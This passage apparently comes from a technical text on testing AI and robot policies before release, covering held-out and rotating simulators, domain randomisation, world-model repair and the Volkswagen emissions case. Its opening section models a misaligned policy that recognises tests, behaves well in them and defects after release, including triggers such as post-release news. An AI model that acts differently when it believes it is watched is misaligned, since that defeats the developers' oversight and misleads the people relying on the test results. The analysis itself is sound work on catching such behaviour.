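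A misaligned policy that can recognise the tests chooses the good action in all of them and the bad one after release. An aligned policy gets the same test results, so the tests can't distinguish the two. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the policy has no memory of earlier choices and that the tests look exactly like real use. They call this imperfect recall. The assumption would be strange for a person but is more reasonable for a language model, because developers can run many copies that all start from the same state.

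The policy now has to choose in the same way every time, with some probability *p* of the good action. If the developer releases it only after *N* good actions in *N* tests, its expected payoff is

*pᴺ* × [(1 − *p*) × *R* − *p*]

The first factor is its chance of passing, and the bracket is what it can expect after release. If it always behaves well, it passes but loses 1. If it never does, it fails and gets nothing. The best choice for the policy lies in between:

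*p* = *N*/(*N* + 1) × *R*/(*R* + 1)

For a policy that gains 10 from the bad action, this gives the following results.

| Tests | Chance of the good action each time | Chance of passing every test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% |
| 10 | 83% | 15% |
| 50 | 89% | 0.3% |

Adding tests makes the policy much less likely to pass them all. It also makes a policy that does pass behave well more often after release, because the policy still can't distinguish release from another test. Chen and colleagues call the first effect screening and the second disciplining. However many tests there are, *p* stays below *R*/(*R* + 1), or 91% here, because above that level the policy would do better by not being released.

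If the developer benefits enough from good actions, even a misaligned policy may be worth releasing. The developer can then accept any policy whose share of good actions reaches a threshold just under 91%, and with many tests a misaligned policy will behave well about that often. But this works only if the developer is bound to the rule in advance, which screening doesn't require. Without that commitment, a developer who benefits from releasing the policy will do so whatever the tests show, so the policy has no reason to behave well.

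Tewolde and colleagues extend the model to several kinds of situation, such as driving in a city and on a motorway. A policy might then always behave well in one of them because the expected gain from misbehaving is larger in the other. Good results in the city would therefore be poor evidence of how the policy would behave on the motorway.

Tests are rarely indistinguishable from real use, so Chen and colleagues also let the policy observe clues about whether it is being tested. Screening still works with enough tests if every clue the policy might see after release also appears in tests with at least some minimum probability. But the number of tests needed can be very large. Suppose a policy misbehaves half the time when a situation looks real and never when it looks like a test. If 95% of the tests look real, the policy has a 0.2% chance of passing ten of them. If only 1% look real, it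 has a 95% chance of passing ten, and even after 1,000 tests its chance is still 0.7%. This is a strong argument for replaying real conversations instead of writing artificial ones.

The condition fails if some clue appears only after release. Past conversations can't mention next month's news, for example, so a policy that misbehaves only when it reads about events after the last test would pass every replay. The model also assumes that the developer rejects a policy that fails. If the developer instead retrains it on the replayed conversations, this corrects its behaviour in similar situations but may leave it unchanged in situations that a replay can't contain.

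## Held-out and rotating simulators

Developers need evidence from outside the test that shaped a policy to catch failures the test can't produce. For example, a replay of last month's conversations doesn't include next month's news, and a warehouse simulator with too much grip won't show a robot sliding when it brakes late. Developers can hold some evidence back from development and use it only for a final or occasional check. They can also replace the test periodically so that nobody has long to adapt to it.

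### What developers can hold back

The warehouse developers could hold back any of three tests: some deliveries in their usual simulator, a second simulator that other people built differently, or trials on the real floor. Policy B, which brakes late, would get a different result on each.

| Held back | B's success rate | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| New deliveries in the same simulator | 85% | Luck, and tuning to particular deliveries | Everything the simulator gets wrong |
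| A second simulator with less grip | 73% | Errors that the two simulators don't share | Errors that they share |
| Real deliveries | 70% | Any simulator error that matters in the conditions tested | Rare failures and untested conditions |

B's drop to 73% doesn't prove B is a bad policy, because the second simulator could be the inaccurate one. But the developers can use it to decide which policy to try first on the real floor. If the second team had copied the first team's friction measurement, B would have scored 85% again.

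Real trials can expose errors that nobody thought of, but the number of trials is usually small. Ten deliveries have about a 90% chance of missing a failure that happens once in a hundred deliveries.

Real trials are also less independent than they look if the developers have already used them. *Physical AI* notes that "zero-shot" transfer usually means only that nobody fine-tuned the policy on the real robot. The developers may still have used real data to set the simulator's parameters or choose which saved version of the policy to release.

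*From Digital to Physical* (2026) used real robots to check policies that an AI agent had developed. Averaged over four tasks, these policies succeeded in 64% of simulated trials and 68% of real ones, compared with 53% and 51% for reference policies with the same budget. The gain therefore appeared on real robots as well as in simulation. But the policies had also trained on real data, so the experiment doesn't show how well a policy trained without real-robot data would transfer.

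A held-out check is more informative when it is run both before and after tuning than when it is run only after. *PrimeSim* (2026) trains a policy inside a learned world model and measures its success before and after 200 training steps, both in the world model and in a separate physics simulator. If success rises only in the world model, the policy has probably learned to exploit it.

### Testing policies in an unfamiliar simulator

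In *PolySim*, Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated humanoid robot to imitate 14 human motions in one physics engine and tested it in others. An attempt counted as a failure if the body's average position error ever exceeded half a metre.

| Trained in | Success in IsaacGym | Success in IsaacSim | Success in Genesis | Success in MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IsaacGym | 100% | 32.1% | 22.9% | 50.0% |
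| IsaacSim | 14.3% | 95.7% | 60.0% | 3.6% |
| Genesis | 4.3% | 72.1% | 100% | 12.1% |

Each policy would have easily passed a gate in the engine it was trained in but been flagged by one in almost any other engine. The table doesn't show which engine is closest to reality. A policy that fails in MuJoCo might work on a real robot, so a developer who treats every such failure as final will reject some good policies.

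In one case, results in a held-out simulator matched those on the real machine. *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (2026) describes a digging policy trained in IsaacGym. It succeeded more than 90% of the time both on a real excavator and in a second simulator with a more accurate soil model. A version trained without the main randomisation succeeded less than 20% of the time in both. This is weak evidence that the second simulator could separate two similar policies, because the obstacles differed between the two tests and a gap of 70 points is easy to detect.

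Developers can also combine simulators. Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, tested lane-keeping software in two general-purpose driving simulators, BeamNG and Udacity, to predict on which roads it would fail in a third, a detailed replica of a small electric car. One driving model's steering errors were smaller in BeamNG and larger in Udacity than in the replica, so the combined errors were closer to those in the replica.

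The combination predicted failures better than either simulator alone in four of six cases. In one of the other two, its failure probabilities correlated less well with the replica's than either simulator's did. When the researchers used driving quality to predict failures, BeamNG alone had a higher correlation than the combination every time. The combination mainly protected them from relying on the worse simulator, which is useful because developers rarely know in advance which simulator is worse. But the replica they used as a reference was also a simulator, so the researchers couldn't detect errors that all three shared.

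Biagiola and colleagues multiplied the failure probabilities from two simulators, so a failure counted only if it occurred in both. This avoids false alarms, but a release gate would often need the opposite rule, under which a policy must pass in every simulator.

### When simulators share their mistakes

Suppose the errors of *k* simulators have the same standard deviation σ, and any two of them have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is

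(1/*k*²) × [*k*σ² + *k*(*k* − 1)ρσ²]

so its standard deviation is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*k*)

More simulators shrink the second term under the root but leave the first unchanged.

| Number of simulators | Error left if ρ = 0 | Error left if ρ = 0.5 | Error left if ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 71% | 87% | 97% |
| 4 | 50% | 79% | 96% |
| 10 | 32% | 74% | 95% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 71% | 95% |

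Averaging the scores from four simulators with independent errors halves the error of a single simulator. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four simulators reduces the error only to 79%, and adding more can't reduce it below 71%. These figures also assume that the errors average zero, so averaging doesn't remove a bias that every simulator shares, such as overrating late braking by 15 points.

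Unlike errors that candidates share, errors that simulators share don't cancel when developers compare policies. They also make the simulators look more trustworthy than they are. If two simulators' errors each have standard deviation σ and their correlation is ρ, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of σ × √(2(1 − ρ)). With a typical error of 10 points each and a correlation of 0.9, the scores will typically differ by only 4.5 points. Developers who use that difference to estimate the error will underestimate it by more than half.

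Simulators can share mistakes even when their code has nothing in common. Lei and colleagues used one specification of the robot's masses, friction settings and motor properties in all their engines to make the engines comparable. An error in a specified mass would therefore appear in every engine. Two world models trained on the same recordings may both lack examples of falls, and two simulated customers may run on the same language model. To estimate how strongly the simulators' errors are correlated, developers need real-world results for several policies.

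### Domain randomisation as rotation within a family

Varying one simulator takes much less work than building several. In domain randomisation, the developers choose a range for each uncertain parameter, such as friction, mass or motor delay, and draw new values for every episode. The warehouse robot then runs on a different floor each time and can't rely on any particular grip. This effectively rotates the simulator every episode, but only within a family that the developers have defined and the policy trains on.

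*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) gives conditions under which this is enough. The main one is that reality matches one simulator in the family, although nobody needs to know which.

The central step of their proof bounds the trained policy's loss in the simulator that matches reality. A policy's loss in a simulator is how far it falls short of the best policy for that simulator. Suppose the family has *M* simulators and some policy loses at most *C* in each. In the ideal case, training on the whole family finds the policy with the lowest average loss, so its average loss is also at most *C* and its losses add up to at most *M* × *C*. No loss can be negative, so its loss in the simulator that matches reality is also at most *M* × *C*. For example, if there are ten possible floors and some policy loses at most 2 points on each, the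 trained policy loses at most 20 points on the real one.

A policy needs memory to keep its loss small on every floor. It can then brake gently at first, note how far it slides and adjust. If it can also recover from these early experiments, its total loss over *H* steps grows roughly as √*H*, so the loss per step shrinks as runs get longer. If the robot instead knocks over a shelf on its first test stop and can't continue, it can't use what it learned, and the loss can grow in proportion to *H*.

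Friction varies continuously, so the chance of drawing exactly the real value is zero. Chen, Hu and colleagues therefore also require that some share of the draws fall near the real value, and that the policy's score change smoothly there. They replace *M* with one divided by that share, so the factor is 20 if 5% of the draws are close enough. A wider range is more likely to include the real floor's friction, but a smaller share of training then takes place near it.

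### Adjusting the family with real results

Developers can use real trials to set the ranges instead of fixing them in advance. *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (Muratore, Eilers and colleagues, 2020) describes a method for this called Bayesian domain randomisation. The method picks a mean and a variance for each uncertain parameter, trains a policy in simulators drawn from that distribution, and runs the policy a few times on the real robot. It then uses a statistical model, which predicts real scores from the means and variances, to pick the next distribution.

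The method searches only for distributions that produce good policies, without trying to match the robot's physics. In a trial that used a second simulator in place of the real robot, it still estimated two masses to within 1% and 4% of their true values.

The researchers compared the Bayesian method with other methods in 700 real runs on two tasks, swinging a pendulum upright and catching a ball on a string in a cup. Policies trained without randomisation solved both tasks in simulation but failed on the real machines. With fixed randomisation, the median policy solved the pendulum task, but the results varied widely. The Bayesian method was more consistent and also did better on the ball task. For the pendulum, its final parameter means differed from the manufacturer's values by less than 10%, so a small change in the simulator family can matter a good deal.

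The comparison slightly favours the Bayesian method, because it learned from real trials and fixed randomisation didn't. Once developers use real trials to choose the family, those trials are no longer a held-out check, so measuring the final policy requires new real runs, which the researchers had here.

### When reality lies outside the family

If the real floor lies outside the family, Chen, Hu and colleagues' guarantee no longer applies, though a policy can still work by luck or because it is cautious. In their review, Muratore and colleagues quote a more optimistic hypothesis from Jakobi in 1997, that controllers will transfer if they work reliably in a suitably noisy simulation, however inaccurate that simulation is.

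Lei and colleagues argue against relying on randomisation within a single physics engine. Randomising friction doesn't change the engine's contact solver or motor model, so the randomised versions all stay close to that engine. For one motion, policies trained with randomisation in a single engine succeeded only 10% of the time in MuJoCo. Training in two engines didn't improve on this, but training in three raised success to 100%. Over all 14 motions, training in the three engines together gave a 56.4% success rate in MuJoCo, while training in one gave between 3.6% and 50%. Their policies also worked on a real humanoid, though the paper gives no success rates.

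Their proof that a mixture of engines is closer to reality than any single engine assumes that some mixture is closer, which nobody can check without real data. If all the engines err in the same direction, mixing them won't bring the policy nearer to reality than the best engine would.

Tuning to a family of simulators is sometimes what developers want. If they will sell the robot to 200 warehouses whose floors cover the simulated range, they need a policy that does well across that range. They then only have to decide how to weigh the floors. Optimising the average favours common conditions, while a method that concentrates on the worst cases may give up some performance on ordinary ones. Muratore and colleagues saw this trade-off in simulated balancing tasks, where one such method did better at low friction and worse at the standard settings.

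### A rotation scheme

For the warehouse, the developers could train and debug in an open simulator while a separate team runs a second one as the gate and reports only whether each candidate passed. The team would keep a third in reserve for candidates about to be released. After a set number of verdicts, it would give the developers access to the gate simulator, make the reserve the new gate, and prepare a new reserve.

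The replacement simulator has to differ in whatever a policy might exploit, so new random seeds or repainted shelves are not enough. It could have a different contact solver, friction measurements from another site, or a success check that someone else wrote.

How often to rotate should depend more on the number of candidates submitted than on the time elapsed, because a team that submits 200 candidates in a month learns more about the gate than one that submits five in a year. The reserve should test very few candidates, because each additional one is another chance for a bad policy to pass by luck.

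Each change of simulator also breaks the series of scores. If the policy in service scored 83% in the old gate and a candidate scores 80% in the new one, the candidate may still be better. The simplest solution is to run the policy in service in the new gate as well. If it scores 76% there, the candidate is 4 points ahead. For a longer record, the team can run several reference policies in both versions and fit a line:

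new score = *a* + *b* × old score

The line is reliable only for policies similar to the reference policies. If the reference policies all brake early, the line may convert a late-braking policy's score inaccurately.

Developers must retire a held-out simulator once its results have shaped the candidates. That happens immediately if they watch its failed runs or train on them, and gradually if they learn only whether candidates passed. They should also retire it if candidates keep improving in it but no longer improve in reality. They can still use a retired simulator for training and to catch old faults that return. Training on it alongside the other simulators is better than training on one simulator after another. Lei and colleagues found that policies trained on three engines in sequence did worse in IsaacGym than those trained on two, which they attribute to forgetting.

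### What it costs

Computing time may be the smaller burden. In Lei and colleagues' system, one round of training took 2.1 seconds with IsaacGym, 4.7 with Genesis and 5.0 with three engines running in parallel. The slowest engine largely determines the length of a round, so adding engines to Genesis added only 0.3 seconds, while going from IsaacGym alone to all three would more than double the time.

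Engineering work is harder to reduce. In *Too Much of a Good Thing*, a position paper on humanoid robots, Morgenstein (2026) argues that measurements used to match one simulator to a robot may not carry over to another simulator. A team that has spent months calibrating one therefore tends to stay with it. Biagiola and colleagues report that a faithful replica of a specific vehicle can take up to five years to develop. A roughly calibrated second simulator takes less work to build but will raise more false alarms.

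Secrecy also makes failures harder to diagnose. A developer who learns only that her policy failed may spend days looking for a fault she could have found in a minute from a recording of the run.

Real trials can be combined with simulated ones to save some money. *Physical AI* describes a method that runs the same policy in a few matched real and simulated trials, then uses the difference to correct a large number of further simulated runs:

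estimated real value = average of the many simulated scores + average of (real − simulated) in the matched trials

For the same precision, this approach needs 20% to 25% fewer real trials than testing on hardware alone. The reduction is modest, and the matched trials have to use the policy the developers plan to release.

### Car emissions under a fixed test

Car manufacturers in Europe have spent decades optimizing their cars for a laboratory test. The European Union limits the average carbon dioxide emissions of each manufacturer's new cars and measures them in a laboratory, where each car follows a set schedule of speeds. The laboratory is the simulator and the car is the policy. The gap between simulator and deployment is the percentage by which emissions on the road exceed the official value.

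Under the New European Driving Cycle, the gap grew from 4% for cars registered in 2001 to about 37% for those registered in 2016, according to *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), a report from the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation. Most of this growth could have happened legally. ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* (2014) explains that the cycle's designers never meant it to measure average fuel use, and that manufacturers could exploit some of its features to get low results. For example, a manufacturer might choose gear ratios that suit the cycle's gentle acceleration.

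ICCT (2017) compared more than 1.5 million cars and found that the gap between official and real-world fuel consumption had also grown in the United States, China and Japan, but fastest in the EU. In ICCT's *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high* (2017), Uwe Tietge links the slower American growth to independent tests of cars already on the road. That is plausible, but the regions also had different test cycles and taxes, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the independent tests.

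### Tuning to the test and detecting it

According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of September 2015, Volkswagen's software used the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure to recognise the official emissions test. In the laboratory, a car on rollers follows a known schedule of speeds with little steering. When the signals matched a test, the software ran the emission controls fully. On the road it made them less effective, and nitrogen oxide emissions rose to between 10 and 40 times the permitted level. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving the cars on roads with portable instruments.

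A car merely tuned to an emissions test would emit the same amount on a road if someone drove the same cycle under the same conditions. Its emissions rise in ordinary driving because ordinary driving differs from the test cycle. Volkswagen's cars could emit far more under the same driving conditions when their software did not recognise a test. An inspector can look for such software by changing something that should not affect emissions, such as the position of the steering wheel, during the test.

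Policy B resembles the tuned car because it brakes late everywhere. A policy that braked early only when its camera images looked simulated would resemble Volkswagen's cars. A new simulator with a different floor could expose B, but not the second policy if the new simulator's images still looked simulated.

### After the cycle changed

In 2017 the EU began replacing the old cycle with the Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure, which better represents ordinary driving. Using fuel records that drivers enter on a German website, Díaz and colleagues put the average gap for cars registered in 2018 at 30% under the old test and about 8% under the new one. In the same records, the gap under the new test had risen to 11% or 12% by 2021 to 2023, and it appeared to level off in 2024.

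New cars have also had to carry fuel meters since 2021. Data from about 8 million of these cars show a larger gap, at 18% for cars registered in 2021 and 19% for 2023, excluding plug-in hybrids. The difference between 12% and 19% comes from the data sources, probably because the website covers mainly private cars and company cars tend to have larger gaps. The gap appears to be growing slowly in both sources, although the meter data covered only 13% of the cars registered in 2023.

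Plug-in hybrids, which run on a battery or a combustion engine, did much worse. Their emissions exceeded the official values by 265% for cars registered in 2021 and 401% for 2023. *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, by the campaign group T&E, reports 145 grams per kilometre on the road for 2024 cars, against 24 in the test. This is mainly because the official calculation assumes that people drive on electricity far more than they do. Similarly, a warehouse simulator could model every delivery correctly and still mislead developers by including too few deliveries on the ramp.

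Together, the errors greatly reduced what the regulation achieved. Among cars with an exhaust, including plug-in hybrids, average official emissions fell by 16% between 2018 and 2023, while estimated emissions on the road fell by 1%.

The change of test also required linking old results to new ones. ICCT's *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* (2024), an earlier report in the series, divides the new values by 1.21 to compare them with the old ones. During the changeover, manufacturers had to meet a target under the old cycle, while their results under the new cycle would set the starting point for later targets. T&E's *Ending the cheating and collusion* warned that they could therefore aim for low results in the old test and high ones in the new. It calculated that raising the starting point by 10 grams per kilometre would remove more than half of the fuel savings planned up to 2025. A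 robot developer could exploit a change of gate in the same way, by submitting a deliberately weak reference policy.

Even with road data, regulators still have to decide to update a test. The EU plans to correct its assumption about electric driving again in 2027, and T&E reports that the carmakers' association wants to cancel the change. In June 2026, electrive's *ICCT study finds high CO₂ emissions from modern plug-in hybrids* (2026) reported that a preliminary draft in the European Parliament would suspend future corrections.

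## Repairing or discounting the parts of a simulator that policies exploit

A held-out test can show the warehouse developers that policy B's score is inflated, but their training simulator still overstates grip, so the next policy trained in it will probably brake late too. The developers can repair the simulator or give policies less credit for results that depend on its doubtful parts. Either way, they need to know where the simulator is wrong, and policies that exploit its errors can help them find out.

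### Harder scenarios and simulator errors

Adversarial testing often targets the policy. A search program moves pallets, adds weight to the load or dims the lights until the policy fails in simulation, and developers improve the policy on those cases. In adversarial reinforcement learning, a second learner disturbs the robot's motion or sensor readings during training. This can make a policy more robust, but every scenario still takes place on the simulated floor, so the search might find a corner where B clips a pallet but won't find the slide that makes B fail in reality. Some of the failures it does find may occur only in the simulator, and training a policy to avoid them reduces its performance with no real-world benefit.

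A search can attack the simulator instead, by looking for policies whose simulated and real values differ. B would then count as a discovery, and the developers would respond by correcting the floor. Dann, Mansour and Mohri develop this approach in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*. They treat the construction of a simulator as a game in which one player chooses a simulator and the other chooses the policy that it misjudges most. The best simulator is the one that minimises

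max over policies π of | simulated value of π − real value of π |

This is a minimax objective, because it minimizes the largest error. The warehouse simulator has an error of 0 points for A and 15 for B. A simulator that overrated both by 8 points would be slightly worse on average but better by this objective. It would also rank them correctly, at 88% and 78%. But the objective doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. A simulator that underrated A by 8 points and overrated B by 8 would have the same worst error and put B ahead, at 78% to 72%.

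Developers usually train a world model to minimise its average prediction error on recorded data, which is a different goal from valuing policies correctly. Dann and colleagues give the example of a room where a television shows static. A simulator that leaves out the static predicts the room badly, but it gives every policy the right value if the static doesn't affect the task. A simulator can also be accurate almost everywhere but wrong about one transition that a policy can learn to repeat.

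### Training a critic to find the errors

Nobody can calculate the worst policy directly, because that would require the real value of every policy. Dann and colleagues therefore use a critic, a neural network that learns to tell real outcomes from simulated ones. It receives a state, an action and a possible next state, and returns a score *D*. Training the critic increases

average of [ *D*(state, action, real next state) − *D*(state, action, simulated next state) ]

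and training the simulator decreases it. The critic's scores for two next states may differ by no more than the distance between those states, since it could otherwise make the gap as large as it liked. The largest possible gap for a given state and action is then the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to shift the simulated outcomes, on average, to match the real ones. If the robot always stops 30 centimetres further on when it brakes hard on the real floor, the distance is 30 centimetres.

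The critic can find errors only in situations that the data contain. This limits the guarantee that Dann and colleagues prove, which is that no policy's simulator error exceeds

γ × *L* × κ × average one-step error in the data

Here γ is the discount factor, and *L* is the most that the value of the rest of a run can change per unit of distance in the next state. The coverage constant κ measures how often policies visit each situation relative to its share of the data. Suppose a late-braking policy spends five steps per run close to a shelf at high speed, and 1% of the recorded steps come from that situation. Ignoring the discount factor, κ is then at least 5/0.01 = 500. If the developers raise that share to 10%, the situation requires a κ of only 50. If the data contains no such steps, κ is infinite and the guarantee is useless.

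### Turning simulator error into a reward

To decide what data to collect, Dann and colleagues define a second reinforcement-learning problem. It has the same states, actions and real transitions as the original task, but the reward at each step is the simulator's one-step error. A policy that maximises this reward goes wherever the simulator predicts badly and stays there. They prove that

largest simulator error of any policy ≤ γ × *L* × highest total error that a policy can collect

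The paper calls the two problems dual, but this theorem gives only an upper bound. A policy can find many simulator errors that don't affect its score, for example by driving around an empty corner where the simulator always places the robot slightly too far left. The television would cause the same problem. The critic compares whole states, so it would keep rewarding a policy for watching the static that the simulator leaves out.

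The complete method is a loop. A data-collecting policy runs in the real environment, the critic learns to distinguish the recorded outcomes from simulated ones, and the simulator learns to reduce the gap that the critic measures between them. The data-collecting policy then trains with that gap as its reward and collects the next batch in the real environment.

In an earlier scheme from 2012, Ross and Bagnell repeatedly fitted a model to all the data collected so far, computed a good policy in it, and ran that policy in the real system to collect more. They chose the policy to perform the task, so it exposed an error mainly when the error made some behaviour look attractive. Dann and colleagues use a policy to seek out the errors themselves, which should find more of them but may involve running real trials on errors that no useful policy would encounter.

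Both schemes rely on real data from situations where the model is likely to be wrong. For the warehouse, that means driving a real robot at a shelf and braking late. Developers could do this with a padded shelf and a light load, but a driving company can't collect data on near-collisions with pedestrians this way. Dann and colleagues leave to future work the settings where developers can't freely choose what data to collect.

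### Experiments with error-seeking data collection

In their first experiment, an agent moves across a plane divided by a wall with a small gap in the middle. A strong wind inside and in front of the gap pushes the agent downwards. The first simulator learned from random movements, which rarely reached the gap, so it predicted the wind badly. The critic gave high error scores to the wall and the windy passage, and the next rounds of data collection concentrated there. The final simulator reproduced the wind.

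The next experiment used five simulated machines, from a pendulum to a running cheetah. The initial data contained few examples of situations where the motion changes abruptly, such as when a foot hits the ground. Dann and colleagues compared their loop with a model fitted to the initial data in the usual way, and measured prediction error in those situations and over the whole range of situations.

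| Machine | Sensitive situations, usual fit | Sensitive situations, loop | Whole range, usual fit | Whole range, loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.178 | 0.081 | 0.055 | 0.076 |
| Reacher | 0.154 | 0.100 | 0.108 | 0.080 |
| Hopper | 0.140 | 0.075 | 0.100 | 0.068 |
| Swimmer | 0.383 | 0.205 | 0.282 | 0.184 |
| Cheetah | 0.235 | 0.135 | 0.232 | 0.134 |

The loop reduced the error in sensitive situations on every machine, by a factor of 1.55 to 2.2. But for the pendulum, the error over the whole range rose by more than a third, so the repair made the simulator worse elsewhere. The comparison also favours the loop, because the other model received no additional data. Any new data covering the sensitive situations might have produced some of the gain, even without a critic to choose them.

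Giving the newly targeted data too much weight also made the results worse. On the hopper, capping that data at three times the normal weight gave an error of 0.077 in sensitive situations. With a cap of ten times, the error was 0.119 and varied more between runs.

A third experiment gave both methods the same amount of data, a million steps in the environment that stood in for reality. The comparison method collected its data by learning the task and fitted its simulator in the usual way. Dann and colleagues then trained a new policy entirely inside each simulator and tested it in the stand-in environment. The policies from the loop's simulators came close to the best possible score on all four tasks, while those from the other simulators failed on three, including swinging up a pendulum. This is better evidence that the loop reduces exploitation, but the methods differed in both data and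 training objective, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. In all these experiments, "reality" was another simulator, where crashes do no physical damage.

### Feeding the new policy's rollouts back into the world model

Recent robot systems use a simpler version of this idea. From time to time, they run the policy being improved outside the world model and add the results to the model's training data. They don't train a separate policy to look for errors, because the policy being improved will find some of them anyway.

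*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applied this to policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot-arm movements. The researchers first trained a video world model on 1,500 rollouts of the original policy in LIBERO, a simulated set of robot-arm tasks that stood in for reality. They then improved the policy by reinforcement learning inside the world model, collected 1,000 LIBERO rollouts with the improved policy, updated the world model once, and continued training the policy in it. Before the update, the policy's success rate kept rising in the world model but lagged behind in LIBERO. Afterwards, the two rates agreed more closely.

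They also checked whether the gain came simply from having more data, using two groups of LIBERO tasks.

| World model's training data | Policy's success in LIBERO |
|---|---|
| None (original policy, no further training) | 50.0% |
| 1,500 rollouts of the original policy | 75.8% |
| 2,500 rollouts of the original policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 rollouts of the original policy and 1,000 of the improved one | 82.5% |

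Another 1,000 rollouts from the original policy added 1.7 points, while the same number from the improved policy added 6.7. This is the clearest evidence that it matters which policy collects the data. The paper doesn't report how much results varied between training runs, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain.

WoVR also starts some simulated runs shortly before the point where a task usually goes wrong, so prediction errors have less time to build up. Without this feature, success fell from 82.5% to 79.7%.

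On a physical Franka arm, WoVR raised the average success rate over three tasks from 51.1% to 80.0%, while an earlier world-model method reached 64.5%. On a less precise Piper arm, WoVR raised success from 15.5% to 28.9%, while the earlier method reached 18.9%. Each method had 30 trials per task. WoVR's lead over the earlier method is about 2.4 standard errors on the Franka and 1.6 on the Piper. These trials tested WoVR as a whole, so they don't show how much of the gain came from updating the world model.

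In *World-VLA-Loop*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran the cycle with a physical arm that had to place a cup on a plate and push a cube into a dustpan. Their world model predicts the next video frames and whether the attempt succeeds. They trained it on near misses, such as a gripper closing just beside a cup, because earlier models tended to show these as successes. In one real-world test, the model's video showed the right outcome 90% of the time when its training data included near misses and 54% when it did not.

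| Policy | Cup on plate, successes in 30 real trials | Cube into dustpan, successes in 30 real trials |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4 | 8 |
| After training in the first world model | 11 | 12 |
| After training in the updated world model | 15 | 16 |

The policy trained in the first world model sometimes moved the gripper in front of the cube, exploiting the model's bad predictions of what that movement would do. Liu and colleagues added this policy's real rollouts to the training data and updated the model. They then trained a new policy from the original starting point, so it didn't inherit the exploit, and this policy pushed the cube more precisely. They illustrate the change with examples but don't measure how often the exploit occurred before or after it.

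Across the two tasks, successes in 60 trials rose from 12 to 23 after the first round and 31 after the second. The improvement over the original policy is clear, but the second round's gain is only about 1.5 standard errors. There was also no comparison with an equal amount of other new data, so the real trials don't establish that feeding back the policy's own mistakes caused the second gain.

### Repairing a world model from preferences

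Collecting real failures can be expensive or dangerous, so with RENEW, Bhamidipaty and colleagues try to repair a world model without running anything in the real environment. A person picks the more physically realistic of two short simulated clips. Most people can see that an agent shouldn't pass through a wall, even if they couldn't solve the maze.

The repair treats the world model's own probabilities as a prediction of the person's choice. Let ℓ be the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to each step of a clip. Then

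probability that the person prefers clip 1 = 1 / (1 + exp(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁))

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.2 to a step through a wall and 0.05 to a step blocked by the wall. The formula predicts that people will choose the clip of the step through the wall 80% of the time. When they choose the clip of the blocked step, training lowers the probability of the step through the wall relative to the blocked step. The question has to be about realism, because someone asked which clip is better at solving the maze might choose the shortcut through the wall and reinforce the error.

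RENEW chooses which states to ask about by training three copies of the model and starting more clips where the copies disagree. After 1,600 answers, it raised the share of correctly predicted steps in four sizes of maze from 84–88% to 94–97%. Asking about randomly chosen states reached 90–93%. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, 100,000 answers about random states made the model worse, raising its error from 0.038 to 0.043, while RENEW lowered the error to 0.026. Training on correct answers can therefore damage a model if it overwrites what the model already predicted well.

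These results cover only prediction errors in small puzzles and simple control tasks, and a program that knew the true rules gave all the answers. Learning a model from preferences alone took about a million answers to match 1,000 recorded steps. The method also suits glaring errors better than subtle ones. In the warehouse, people would notice a robot passing through a shelf, but they might not notice one that stops half a metre too soon because the simulated floor has slightly too much grip.

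### Penalising uncertain predictions

Developers who can't repair a simulator can discourage policies from relying on its uncertain parts. They usually detect these parts with an ensemble, a set of models trained on the same data from different random starting points. The models' predictions tend to agree where the data are plentiful and differ where the data are sparse.

MOPO, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020, subtracts a penalty from the reward at every step:

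penalised reward = reward − λ × *u*(state, action)

Here *u* is an estimate of the model's error, such as the spread of the ensemble's predictions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. MOReL, which Kidambi and colleagues introduced in the same year, stops the run instead. If *f*ᵢ is the prediction of model *i*, the run ends with a low reward as soon as

max over *i* and *j* of ‖*f*ᵢ(state, action) − *f*ⱼ(state, action)‖ > threshold

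A gate could use the same rule by counting as a failure every run in which the models' disagreement crosses the threshold. If that happened in 30% of B's runs, B's score could not exceed 70%, however well the simulated robot stopped.

MOPO's penalty gives a guarantee if the error estimate *u* is never smaller than the true one-step error. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the effective horizon is *h* steps. With λ = *h* − 1, a policy's penalised simulated value can't exceed its real value. If the one-step error is δ everywhere, the total penalty is δ × *h* × (*h* − 1), the same as the limit from the simulation lemma. With an error of 0.01 and a horizon of 100 steps, the penalty subtracts 99 from a value that can be at most 100.

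In practice, developers choose a much weaker penalty by trial and error. If it is too weak, the policy can still exploit the simulator. If it is too strong, the policy stays close to the recorded behaviour and learns nothing new, or stops altogether, as when Singh's walking robot learned to end every run immediately.

### Discounting unrealistic video

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, replaced ensemble disagreement with a trained detector of unrealistic video. They had a world model generate short clips from recorded robot movements and compared the clips with the real recordings, including the depth of the scene and the motion of objects. The detector learned to predict the mismatch as a score *H* between 0 and 1, without seeing the real recording. The reward then becomes

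adjusted reward = (1 − α*H*) × reward

People labelled 50 clips as sound or faulty. The detector scored a faulty clip higher than a sound one in about 94% of pairs. A standard measure of image quality did worse than chance, so a sharp picture did not indicate a correct prediction.

Chen and colleagues started from WoVR without its world-model update and trained policies with and without the detector for three groups of LIBERO tasks.

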